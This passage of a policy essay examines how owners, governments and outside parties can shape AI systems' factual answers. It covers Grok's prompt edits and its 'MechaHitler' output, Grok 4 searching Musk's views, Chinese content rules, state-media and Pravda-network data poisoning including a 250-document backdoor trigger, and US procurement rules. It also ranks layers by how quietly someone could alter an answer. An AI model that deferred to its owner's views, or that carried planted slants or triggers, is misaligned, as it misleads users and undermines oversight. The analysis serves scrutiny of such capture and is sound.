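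Somebody edited Grok's prompt again in the early hours of May 14, according to The Decoder (2025), and Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI called the edit unauthorized and admitted that the edit had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's statement that the change had "circumvented" its review process. xAI did not name the person responsible. IT-Online reported that the company promised extra checks and began to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

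According to Dawn, AI specialist David Caswell asked Grok who had changed its instructions, and its answer named Musk as the most likely culprit. That answer is not evidence, because a model has no record of who edits its prompt. It could only be a guess based on what people had written about Musk.

Publishing the prompts did not prevent the next failure. In June, Grok told a user that right-wing violence in the United States tended to be more deadly, which several studies support. Musk said it was "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. By July 6 the prompt encouraged "politically incorrect" answers, and two days later Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler." xAI removed the instruction the same day, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

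The company later blamed an update to separate code instead. It said that the update, made late on July 7, had added old instructions to the bot's input and had been live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced the lines that xAI identified, which included a statement that Grok was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct and an instruction to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. If this account is right, the model received more than the published prompt. An assessor should therefore ask to see the complete input of a live request, not only the prompt file.

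The New York Times measured how changes to xAI's prompts moved Grok's answers to 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago. Its reporters put the questions to Grok through its API, the connection that software developers use, and attached the prompts xAI had used on different dates, so any difference in the answers should come from the instructions and not from a new model. By July 11, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, mainly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the passage that FlowingData (2025) quotes.

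One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok declined to judge with the May prompt, but with the July prompt it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. A version of Grok sold to businesses without these instructions answered the same 41 questions much more neutrally. The sample is small, and the Times scored the answers itself. But Musk publicly complained about particular answers and promised to fix them, and his company then edited the prompt in the direction he wanted. This is much stronger evidence of capture than anything known about America.gov.

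The answers that moved left show that a prompt gives an owner only imprecise control. In a July 12 post that Maginative reproduced, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level." He said a later model would do better because xAI was choosing its training data more carefully. An owner frustrated with the prompt thus has a reason to change the training data instead, which takes longer but is much harder for outsiders to see.

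An AI system can defer to its owner without being instructed to. When users asked the newly released Grok 4 for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said on the subject. xAI explained that the model had reasoned that it had no opinions of its own, so it looked for its maker's. Willison noted that the company added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on independent analysis.

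In 2026, tests turned to the effect of web search. In Convovo's test on American races, Grok mostly refused to pick a candidate when search was off, but OpenAI's model still chose the Democrat in 24 of 30 races, so its lean must come mainly from its weights. Begeek reported that with search on, Grok cited a conservative Christian voter guide in 39 percent of its answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23 percent. 林 (2026) reported in *AI也有政黨傾向？* that in a larger run, where the models had the candidates' names but no search, Grok refused all three times it was asked in 441 of 479 races, and OpenAI's model did so in 43.

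Switching off one layer and asking again is an easy way for an outsider to find where a slant comes from, but it works only if the operator allows it. The results apply to the API; the consumer versions of both products refused to recommend anyone, as OpenAI pointed out when reporters asked. The researchers also could not remove all of the hidden text, which ran to about 1,240 tokens (word fragments) in one request to Grok.

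xAI also now writes a reference work of its own. Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by the company's model, opened in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. By March 2026 AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times, and it has not reviewed readers' corrections since around April, according to *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026). The slant is real but not extreme. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of 1,394 pairs of articles, reports that two earlier comparisons found mostly left-leaning framing in both encyclopedias, with Grokipedia modestly but consistently to the right of Wikipedia. What matters for the map is that the owner of one AI system can now change the sources that other companies' systems retrieve.

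### Control by law in China

Musk's influence over Grok depends on owning it, but the Chinese government can influence models it does not own because the law gives it a say at most layers. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion of the state. If a service could sway public opinion, its provider must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The government's stated aims are to protect national security and the public interest.

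A national standards committee, TC260, set numerical thresholds for these duties in 2024. Developers should sample each source of training text and reject any source whose sample is more than 5 percent illegal or harmful. They should keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords for screening. They also need a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. The model has to refuse at least 95 percent of the first bank and no more than 5 percent of the second. The second bank includes questions on China's political system and history, so a developer cannot comply by making its model refuse all political questions and has to train it to give acceptable answers.

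Outsiders can read the rules but not the question banks, so they have to infer the rules' effects from the models' answers. When asked whether Russia had invaded Ukraine, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek replied that a yes or no "may not fit the official narrative." Mattox and Krosse cite this reply in *When it Comes to AI, the Market for Truth Outperforms the Ministry* to argue against government regulation of AI speech. A single reply is weak evidence, but Messing made a more systematic comparison in 2026. He had a judging model compare the answers of nine current models in pairs, within one language at a time, and ranked the models by how favorable they were to China. DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked first in both Chinese and English. Spot checks found phrases from Chinese state media in its English answers.

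We can't tell from the ranking which layer is responsible, because DeepSeek's training text, post-training and legal duties all push the same way. A different episode suggests that post-training matters a great deal. DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, and about a month later the American company Perplexity released a version it had post-trained to answer questions on about 300 topics it considered censored. A firm with no role in building R1 could change the model's political answers within weeks. Perplexity also decided for itself which topics to include and what a good answer was, and an operator with worse motives could have used the same method.

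### Slant that comes in with the data

A government can affect models it has no legal power over if its text ends up in their training data. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough investigation of this, with six linked studies.

In the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, about 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent, shared long passages with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3 to 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still leave most of this text in the collection.

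The researchers then further trained Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published, on scripted Chinese news. After training on 6,400 articles, the model gave a more favorable answer about China's government than the original model almost 80 percent of the time when asked in Chinese. Training on ordinary Chinese web text had a smaller effect in the same direction. Because the training data for commercial models is secret, the researchers had to rely on comparing those models' answers across languages. Nine raters compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions asked in Chinese and in English, without knowing which language had been used. They rated the answer to the Chinese question as more favorable to the government 75.3 percent of the time, compared with about half the time for questions unrelated to China.

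Across 37 countries with a largely national language, models answered more favorably about the government in that language where the press was less free. This correlation could partly reflect what people in those countries write voluntarily. Messing, one of the study's coauthors, repeated the comparison with 2026 models and found a correlation of -0.89 between press freedom and favorable answers, so the problem persists in newer models. Neither study can show what a commercial model would have answered had it not been trained on state media. The experiment with Llama comes closest, but Llama 2 had been trained on little Chinese text beforehand, so its answers may have been unusually easy to change.

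The risk that a government can influence an AI system's answers depends heavily on the language of the question. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, found 118 million state-media articles in a widely used set of training text. State media of every kind made up 0.2 to 0.6 percent of pages in English, compared with 17.8 percent in Uyghur and 7.8 percent in Belarusian. Within English-language state media, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. The last jump came mostly because independent broadcasters had, for good reasons, begun to block the programs that collect text for AI.

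Li and colleagues also let four models look up state media before answering questions about disputed territories. Agreement with Wikipedia fell in 8 of 16 set-ups, rose in 2 and hardly changed in the other 6. The models, such as GPT-4o, were already old in 2026, so the size of the effect may differ now.

Developers can filter such text out. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes doing this with Russian propaganda, arguing that Russian law suppresses opposing views on subjects such as the war, so the text on the web does not represent what Russians think. The argument is reasonable, but whoever runs the filter also decides what counts as propaganda, so the map needs a separate entry for the filter.

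Russia's Pravda network goes further than ordinary state media by publishing huge numbers of pro-Kremlin articles on its websites, apparently for AI systems to read. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) counted the network's English pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use. There were 37 in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later, in an archive that collects roughly two billion pages a month. To test whether a model had absorbed such material, DFRLab gave a large Meta model from 2024 the openings of known articles and checked whether it could complete them. The model reproduced almost word for word an article from the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. But it could not reproduce anything from another Russian operation that had nearly 10,000 pages in the archive. DFRLab could not test Pravda itself this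 way because most of its pages are newer than the model.

DFRLab supports its warning with an experiment in which 250 planted documents were enough to compromise a model. Those documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, which is much simpler than changing what a model says about Ukraine.

The evidence on retrieval is mixed. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported for NewsGuard that ten chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims 33 percent of the time. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* criticized NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and reported a separate test of four chatbots, with 13 questions and 416 answers. Only 5 percent of the answers supported a false claim, and 8 percent cited a Pravda site, often with a warning. Nearly all of those citations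 were in answers to obscure questions that hardly anyone except Pravda had written about.

Other counts fall in between, partly because they measure different things. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) found that almost a fifth of four chatbots' answers on the war in Ukraine cited sources linked to the Russian state, though citing a source does not mean endorsing it. Euronews (2026) reported in July that a small model from the French company Mistral had supported a false story about President Zelensky and cited an outlet under EU sanctions. On balance, planted pages seem to have little effect on answers to well-covered questions and a larger effect where nobody else has published. An assessor should therefore test a system on obscure questions within its remit, in every language it serves.

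### Pressure from outside the firm

People outside the firm can also pressure those with access into making changes. The map should therefore list who can fine, ban, sue or stop paying the operator, and on what grounds, though most of these powers exist for good reasons.

Governments are large customers, so their contract decisions can influence how AI firms' models answer. In early 2026 the Trump administration cut Anthropic out of all federal contracts after a dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth justified the decision by saying that the department's AI "will not be woke," according to Forum AI's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics*. A military can reasonably insist on suppliers that permit the uses it plans, and a federal memo on unbiased AI gives agencies a standard for rejecting slanted products. But because Hegseth gave a political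 justification for a dispute about military use, a rival might conclude that it should make its own answers more agreeable to the government, even if no one asked it to.

Regulators can demand documents from AI companies. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It says it wants to find out whether the companies have misled or harmed consumers. A subpoena doesn't itself change an AI system's answers, but responding to one is expensive, and the agency chooses whom to investigate.

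State attorneys general can sue AI companies over what their systems produce. MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) reported on December 1 that the state had sued Musk, xAI, X and SpaceX, claiming that Grok had made sexual images of real children in the state and that the companies had ignored staff warnings. Missouri's then attorney general, Andrew Bailey, used similar consumer protection powers very differently in July 2025, when he wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested that such answers might deceive consumers.

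The two cases are easier to tell apart by what the company would have to do to end the pressure than by the officials' stated purpose, because both officials said they were protecting the public. xAI could satisfy New Mexico by preventing the images, which would not affect any politician's reputation. The companies in the Missouri case could satisfy Bailey only by changing an opinion about the president or refusing to give one.

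Courts can block a service. In July 2025 a Turkish court restricted access to Grok's content after the chatbot insulted President Erdoğan, his late mother and Atatürk, the founder of the republic, according to eWeek. Grok had been abusive that week, and many countries protect people from insults. But in Turkey insulting the president is a crime that prosecutors often use against critics, so an operator that wants to stay in the market has reason to make its chatbot avoid the subject of Erdoğan altogether.

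Advertisers can put pressure on a company by leaving. Apple, Disney and IBM stopped advertising on X in November 2023, after Musk endorsed an antisemitic post and a watchdog found advertisements beside pro-Nazi posts. A company is entitled to decide where its name appears, and this pressure was public. There is no well-documented case of advertisers getting a chatbot's factual answer changed, but a quiet request from a large advertiser would be hard to detect.

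### A worked map

Suppose a country's election commission offers a service called BallotDesk, which answers questions about voting rules and past elections. A contractor operates it using a foreign developer's model. The service retrieves passages from 2,000 approved web pages, many on government ministry sites. A cloud company supplies the output filter. Two years ago, an official audit found errors in the voter register, and the interior minister wants people to stop hearing about it. The minister appoints the commission's head but has no authority over the contractor.

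The list below ranks an AI system's layers by how easily and quietly somebody could use them to change its answer to the question "Did the audit find errors in the voter register?"

1. **Retrieval sources.** The audit report is on the interior ministry's website. A press officer can replace it with a vague summary in ten minutes, and neither the commission nor the contractor has to agree or even know. BallotDesk will go on citing the same address. Only someone who has kept an old copy will notice.
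2. **System prompt.** An engineer at the contractor can add a line that tells the model to describe the audit as inconclusive. This also takes minutes, but the minister needs the commission's head to ask for it and the engineer to agree. The edit leaves an entry in the contractor's log, which the public cannot read.
3. **Output filter.** The commission can ask the cloud company to block any reply that mentions the audit. It costs almost nothing, but every user who asks will get the same refusal, and a journalist would probably spot the pattern within days.
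4. **Choice of model.** The contract allows two other models. A switch takes about a week of testing and changes the answers to everything, with no guarantee that the one about the audit improves.
5. **Post-training.** The commission could pay for a customized model that plays down the errors. That might take six weeks and $50,000, and the developer's staff would have to see the training examples. Once in place, the change would be very hard to find.
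6. **Training data.** The ministry could publish thousands of pages that praise the register and hope that the next model absorbs them. It would wait a year or more for an uncertain result, though its chances improve if few other people write in the national language.

The minister's best way to change BallotDesk's answer is to have the press officer edit the 2,000 pages that the AI system reads. A review limited to the contractor's software would have missed this. If the commission kept its own dated copies of the pages and let BallotDesk read only those, the press officer could no longer change the answer, and the minister's best route would then be through the contractor's engineer.

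## Deciding what the system may rule on and what counts as true

Even if BallotDesk read only its own dated copies of official pages, the interior minister could complain that its answer about the audit broke the service's rules. Whether the complaint succeeds depends on the mandate, which lists the questions a source may rule on and sets the standard its answers must meet. If the mandate requires "truthful and balanced information on public affairs," someone has to decide what "balanced" means whenever an official complains, and whoever decides that controls the answers. If it covers voting rules, certified results and published audits, and requires answers to match the dated documents, the minister has much less room to dispute the answer, because anyone can check it against the audit report.

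### Setting the goal without choosing the answers

Central banks faced a similar problem. In a 1994 paper, *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?*, the economists Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer distinguished goal independence, the freedom to choose what monetary policy should achieve, from instrument independence, the freedom to choose how to achieve it. They argued that a central bank should have only instrument independence. Britain has worked roughly this way since 1997. The government sets an inflation target, currently 2 percent, and a Bank of England committee sets the interest rate. A minister who wants cheaper loans before an election can change the target, but only in public. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the Bank's governor must explain why in an open letter.

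A legislature could likewise choose an AI truth source's subjects and standard of evidence, and leave each answer to the operator. But while anyone can check the published inflation figure to see whether the Bank has missed its target, no such figure exists for truthfulness, so a government that sets "truthfulness" as the goal can easily end up ruling on individual answers. Governments can also legitimately choose whether to aim for 2 or 3 percent inflation next year, but a truth source reports facts, such as last year's inflation, that are not theirs to choose.

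Statistical offices also protect themselves by publishing definitions before results. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics broadly counts people as unemployed if they have no job, are available for work and have looked for it in the past four weeks. Because this definition is set before each monthly figure is known, nobody can choose it to suit the figure. The bureau also publishes five alternative measures for people who object to the official one. An AI operator could do the same for a question such as "Did crime rise last year?" Police records and victim surveys sometimes show opposite trends, so the operator would announce in advance which it will use, or that it will report both.

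A narrow list also lets whoever writes it leave out embarrassing subjects. A minister who got audits removed from BallotDesk's list would not need to tamper with its answers about them. It is safer to define the list by type of document, such as every audit the commission publishes, and to require public notice before anything is removed. A general-purpose chatbot can't list everything people might ask, but its operator could publish a list of subjects on which it accepts outside judgment.

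### A standard for false statements

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, proposed a standard that would fit into such a mandate. They call a system honest if it states only what it believes, and truthful if it states only what is true. They prefer to require truthfulness, because it is hard to establish what a model believes, and because a developer could satisfy an honesty rule by training the model to believe something false. An owner who picked the training data to suit his own views might end up with a model that was honest but wrong.

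No system is right every time, so the proposed rule forbids only negligent falsehoods. A statement is a negligent falsehood if it is unacceptably likely to be false and an AI system of its time could feasibly have detected this. Evaluators first estimate how likely the statement is to be true, using everything now known. They then ask whether comparable AI systems, with the information available at the time, would have flagged it as likely false. In one version, the evaluators and a group of benchmark AI systems each give the statement an accuracy score between 0 and 1, and the statement breaks the rule only if both scores fall below a threshold.

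The system's motive plays no part, which is an advantage because outsiders could not establish motive in the cases of America.gov and Grok's preference for Republican candidates.

Evans and colleagues want penalties to rise steeply with the size of the falsehood. One formula they suggest gives each claim a weight of (1 − accuracy)^a, where a higher a gives relatively more weight to severe falsehoods. Two claims with an accuracy of 0.5 weigh as much as one complete falsehood if a is 1, but it takes eight if a is 3. On hard questions, almost any view passes if the system states it with enough caution. An unqualified claim that a high minimum wage doesn't reduce employment could count as negligent, but it passes if the system adds that many people read the evidence differently.

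The standard's main gap in guarding against capture is that it almost never obliges a system to disclose anything, so America.gov's refusals would have complied with it fully. A system can also meet the standard while misleading users with selected true statements. Evans and colleagues suggest that users could check for this by asking follow-up questions, such as whether a day of independent research would change their minds. A captured system could decline those questions too, although Evans and colleagues hope that refusing would look suspicious. A mandate therefore needs to require answers to the listed questions as well as ban negligent falsehoods.

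Comparing a system with its rivals also works badly if they all learned from the same state media, as may happen in languages with few other sources. Every model would make the same mistake, so none would look negligent. Evans and colleagues describe a version of this problem, in which similar incentives shape all the systems in a field, and suggest that evaluators could build their own system for comparison.

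Two kinds of body would apply the standard. A certification body would examine a whole system before release, so it would need extensive access and some guarantee that the operator deploys the system it submitted. An adjudication body would rule on single statements that someone had challenged, so it would need records of what the system said and in what context.

Evans and colleagues describe how politicians could misuse both certification and adjudication. A captured certifier could require "brainwashed" systems, and a captured adjudicator could censor one claim at a time. Politicians might begin by appointing sympathetic judges. The bias could outlast the people who introduced it if later judges followed the early rulings as precedent or relied on AI evaluators that those rulings had approved. The safeguards they propose are basing rulings on evidence instead of precedent, letting AI systems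 express nearly any view with suitable caveats, and perhaps having several bodies. They concede that more bodies also give a government more chances to capture one. Having at least two still seems worth the risk, because the public can see when the bodies disagree. Evans and colleagues see a rule that bars an opinion regardless of its caveats as a sign that things are going wrong. China's content rules are an obvious example.

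Since 2021, researchers have built tools to measure AI truthfulness much faster than anyone has built institutions to judge it. TruthfulQA, a test that Evans helped write that year, has 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. OpenAI's SimpleQA, from 2024, has more than 4,000 short factual questions and counts declined answers separately from wrong ones, a distinction needed to enforce any duty to answer. Courts occasionally rule on a single statement, but only when somebody sues. In 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host, after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement. The court relied partly on OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes. No independent public body appears to certify systems or adjudicate statements as Evans and colleagues imagined.

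### The American purchasing rules

The US government has instead made truthfulness a requirement in its AI contracts. *Executive Order 14319*, which President Trump signed on July 23, 2025, tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles." The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires the model to be a nonpartisan tool and bars developers from deliberately building in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

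The order names only one ideology as a danger, "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI). *AI Meets DEI* quotes the order's description of DEI, which includes distorting facts about race or sex. That would be a fault under any standard. But the description also includes the "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism, which could cover an accurate summary of research on hiring.

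On December 11, 2025, Russell Vought, the director of the White House budget office, told agencies how to apply the order in memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memo's version of the neutrality principle omits the phrase "such as DEI," which remains in the order. For every language model it buys, an agency must request four things from the vendor: an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad outputs. The agency may also ask for system prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, the results of bias tests, and any changes the vendor made to satisfy a foreign government. The memo discourages agencies from demanding a model's weights.

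Each agency judges whether a vendor complies. Contracts must make the relevant requirements a condition of payment, so that the agency can terminate the contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The White House order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* also requires the vendor to pay for removing the system after such a termination. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. The memo expires after two years, on December 11, 2027, unless the budget director decides otherwise. It doesn't apply to national security systems, free open-source models or AI that a contractor uses incidentally for administration.

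In May 2026, two months after the deadline, the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) gave the department's buyers a clause to insert in contracts. Vendors must test for bias with government-approved questions and check every year that the system complies. Where feasible, the questions must include paired prompts, which are identical except for the side, person or country named. If the government "reasonably determines" that a vendor has materially failed to comply, it sends a written notice and gives the vendor a set period to fix the problem. After that it can withhold payment, suspend functions, record the failure in the vendor's performance history or terminate the contract. The clause does not yet cover the contracts under which outside organizations run the department's laboratories.

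This clause is fairer than the order in one respect, because it forbids a system to "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. But the belief that fraud decided the 2020 election is a viewpoint, and a truthful answer disfavors it. The clause doesn't specify whether truthfulness or neutrality takes priority when they conflict, so the official who enforces it can choose.

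There is a serious case for these rules. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) presents them as protection against models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology, and some models do lean politically. SUN MEDIA's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見* (2026), a compilation of foreign news reports, cites a Washington Post analysis of about 29 sensitive issues, which found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave purely left-leaning arguments on almost all of them. Any buyer may set standards for what it buys, and an assessor would want most of the disclosures on Vought's list. *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), by the law firm Crowell, describes the memo as relatively limited because it bans no particular model, but warns that a vendor who breaks a material requirement could face a fraud suit or a ban from federal contracts.

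The case against the rules is mostly about who applies them. The agencies answer to a president who disputes the record on several matters a model might have to describe. They receive disclosures that the public has no right to see. The rules are aimed mainly at vendors, and the memo provides no outside judge to object if an agency itself adds a slanted instruction to a model it has bought. A vendor can go to court, as SUN MEDIA reports Anthropic did after the Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk, but a smaller firm might find it easier to change its model's answer.

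The government has already retreated from some of the wording. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to a June 2026 draft from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many agencies (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final clause took effect on October 19. It drops most references to the unbiased AI principles and asks vendors to make "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It also caps a vendor's removal costs at 25 percent of the affected order. But the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and "other factors determined by the Government," and suspend a model at any time.

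Corynne McSherry, legal director of the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, told Will (2026, *'Hallelujah'*) that she supports testing for bias but doesn't know what "ideological content" means. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought an official could still use the clause to coerce a vendor, though less easily than under the earlier drafts. The Pentagon has kept the older language. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes an October 20 memo that gives Pentagon buyers templates for enforcing the original principles.

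No termination under M-26-04 appears to have become public, so the fear that the rule will be used politically rests on its wording and on who interprets it. That is still a good reason to change the wording. A vendor can look up and fix a wrong date, but to answer a charge of ideological content it has to find out what the official dislikes. A safer rule would keep the disclosures and the paired prompts, publish both, and replace "ideological neutrality" with a list of questions and required evidence. It would also let someone the agency can't dismiss decide whether a vendor has complied.

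### Whether a source can be neutral

Even an enforcer with no political interests would struggle to apply the neutrality principle. *Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that no system can fully satisfy it. According to the paper, every response to a political question takes some position. Moderate views are political too, and saying nothing helps whichever side is already stronger. Nor can anyone verify neutrality, because the effects of an answer are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden. Training adds technical obstacles, because people with opinions choose the data and rate the answers.

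Fisher and colleagues borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's point that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways developers can still approximate it. For a single question, a system can refuse to answer, offer related information instead, present every reasonable view, or label its own bias. Across all its answers, it can treat users and comparable topics alike, mirror each user's politics, or come with a published account of its biases. The eighth way is to have many systems with different leanings. All eight have drawbacks. Presenting every view can make a baseless one look respectable. Mirroring users would be absurd for a truth source, because it could tell two people that different candidates won the same election.

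Treating users alike is probably the easiest to check. Fisher and colleagues write it as M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L), meaning system M should answer question x about the same way whether it has background information K or L about the user. A tester only has to change one detail about the user and ask again. But a system that refuses every question about elections would pass, so accuracy has to be tested separately.

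The impossibility argument is convincing for value judgments and choices of emphasis, such as whether to call migrants "illegal" or "undocumented," but it is much weaker for facts. A vote count of 306 to 232 is correct even though it helps one party, and a system that reports it doesn't need to be neutral between people who accept the count and people who don't.

Fisher and colleagues sometimes blur this distinction. Their decision tree for choosing a form of answer works easily for "Where can I vote?", but they describe "Is climate change caused by human activity?" as a harder case because people may interpret the tree's questions differently. The climate question is hard to categorize only if public argument decides the category, and in that case any group that argues loudly enough can move a fact from "answer it" to "present both sides". Evans and colleagues have a better test, which treats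 a question as settled if the vast majority of people who investigate it thoroughly agree.

Fisher and colleagues also tested several models from 2024 and early 2025. GPT-4o answered 88.6 percent of 44 official voting questions directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints on 68.8 percent of questions based on the UN's declaration of human rights, although the researchers wanted direct answers. The results are dated, and GPT-4o graded the answers, including its own, but the study's design still shows that sorting questions can't be entirely neutral. The researchers decided that human rights need no balancing view, which is a defensible value judgment. A designer should therefore publish the sorting so that people can contest it.

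### Sorting ten questions

Suppose a candidate won the presidential election in BallotDesk's country by 400,000 votes, and the courts and a full recount upheld the result. The audit later found 12,000 duplicate entries in the voter register. BallotDesk's mandate might sort ten likely questions as follows.

| Question | Category | Permitted form of answer |
|---|---|---|
| When does voter registration close? | Settled fact | The date and the law that sets it |
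| Who won the last presidential election? | Settled fact | The winner and the certified count |
| Did the winner steal that election? | Settled fact | No, with the court rulings and the recount |
| Did the audit find errors in the voter register? | Settled fact | Yes, 12,000 duplicates, with the dated report |
| Did those errors stop anyone from voting? | Disputed evidence | What the auditors checked, what they didn't, and any competing estimates |
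| Do identity checks lower turnout? | Disputed evidence | The range of findings and the best studies on each side |
| How many people will vote by post next time? | Forecast | A range, with its date and method, for comparison with the result |
| Who will win the next election? | Forecast | A refusal, because the mandate excludes predictions about candidates |
| Should sixteen-year-olds have the vote? | Value judgment | The main arguments on each side, without a verdict |
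| Is our voting system fair? | Value judgment | Each party's share of votes and seats, then the main ideas of fairness, without a verdict |

The question of whether the election was stolen belongs in the settled category because the courts and the recount have answered it, and because 12,000 duplicates could not have overturned a margin of 400,000. A nervous operator would be more tempted to call this question political than any other. The commission can check its sorting by swapping the parties. If it would call the question factual had the minister's party lost, it should do the same when that party won.

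BallotDesk may refuse to answer when a question falls outside its published mandate, when the user asks whom to vote for, or when an answer would endanger somebody, such as a request for a poll worker's home address. It must never refuse to state a settled fact on the list. If the evidence is missing, it should say that nobody knows yet rather than refuse. Every refusal should cite the rule behind it, use the same wording for all parties and point to any public documents that might help.

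Moving a question from one category to another can change the system's answer as much as editing the system prompt can. If the commission quietly reclassified the audit question as disputed, the system would present two sides of a settled question. The commission should therefore publish each question's category before the campaign starts, and reclassify a question only after giving public notice and citing new evidence.

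Even a well-sorted list depends on the records behind it. A mandate that treated the official price index as settled fact would have required an AI system in Argentina to repeat INDEC's discredited inflation figure for 2007. When a fact rests on one institution's work, the permitted answer should name the institution and include any credible rival estimate, such as the one from INDEC's displaced experts.

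## Choosing a legal form and protecting the people in charge

A published mandate protects BallotDesk only if the people who apply it can refuse the minister and keep their jobs. The minister appoints the commission's head, so he or she could leave the mandate unchanged and wait to appoint someone who interprets it more favorably. Central banks have had the same weakness for decades. Economists have studied why governments agree to limit their own power over these banks and how often they ignore those limits.

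### Why a government would tie its own hands

In 1977, Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the standard explanation, known as the time-inconsistency argument. Suppose a government promises low inflation, and firms and unions set next year's wages accordingly. Once wages are fixed, the government can gain by breaking its promise, because unexpected inflation makes labor cheaper and firms hire more people. But firms and unions expect this, so they ignore the promise and agree on higher wages. The government then has to allow the inflation they expected just to keep unemployment from rising.

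In a simple version of the model, the government chooses inflation, π, to minimize ½π² − λ(π − πᵉ), where πᵉ is the inflation people expected and λ is how much the government values a surprise. Since πᵉ is fixed when the government chooses, its best choice is π = λ. People anticipate this, so πᵉ = λ as well, the surprise is zero, and the government's loss is ½λ². If it could have bound itself to zero inflation, the loss would have been zero. With λ = 6, the country gets 6 percent inflation and no extra jobs.

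In 1985, Kenneth Rogoff proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does and leaving that person alone. Rogoff also showed that the banker can dislike inflation too much. After a jump in oil prices, for example, such a banker would accept very high unemployment to avoid slightly higher prices.

The argument applies only partly to AI truth sources. A government gains most from a false answer when people trust the source, and people are more likely to trust it if the government leaves it alone. But just before an election, a minister might value one false answer about crime more than the trust it would lose. Users who expect this will discount everything the source reports about crime, including true answers that favor the government. Something like this happened in Argentina, where households adjusted the official price index for its known bias.

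But shoppers notice inflation within months, whereas BallotDesk's users might never learn that it had misled them about the audit. Users who don't find out won't discount its answers, so the government has no reason to bind itself. Regular outside testing would give it one. The argument also fails when the government gains whether or not anyone believes the answer. Argentina paid less interest on its bonds because the official index was low, and would have done so even if nobody had trusted it.

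Rogoff's remedy suggests appointing a head who cares more about accuracy than the minister does. His warning against taking this too far also applies, because a head who feared errors above everything might have the system decline any question that involves some doubt. That would suit a minister who would rather the system didn't answer.

### Measuring independence

*Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) scores the central bank laws of up to 72 countries for each decade from the 1950s to the 1980s. It rates 16 features from 0 to 1, using only the written law, and combines them in four weighted groups. The last column of the table suggests counterparts for an AI truth source.

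| Group | Weight | What earns the top score | Counterpart for an AI truth source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's head | 0.20 | A term of more than eight years, appointment by the bank's own board, no provision for dismissal, no other government job | The same protections for whoever approves the rules for answering |
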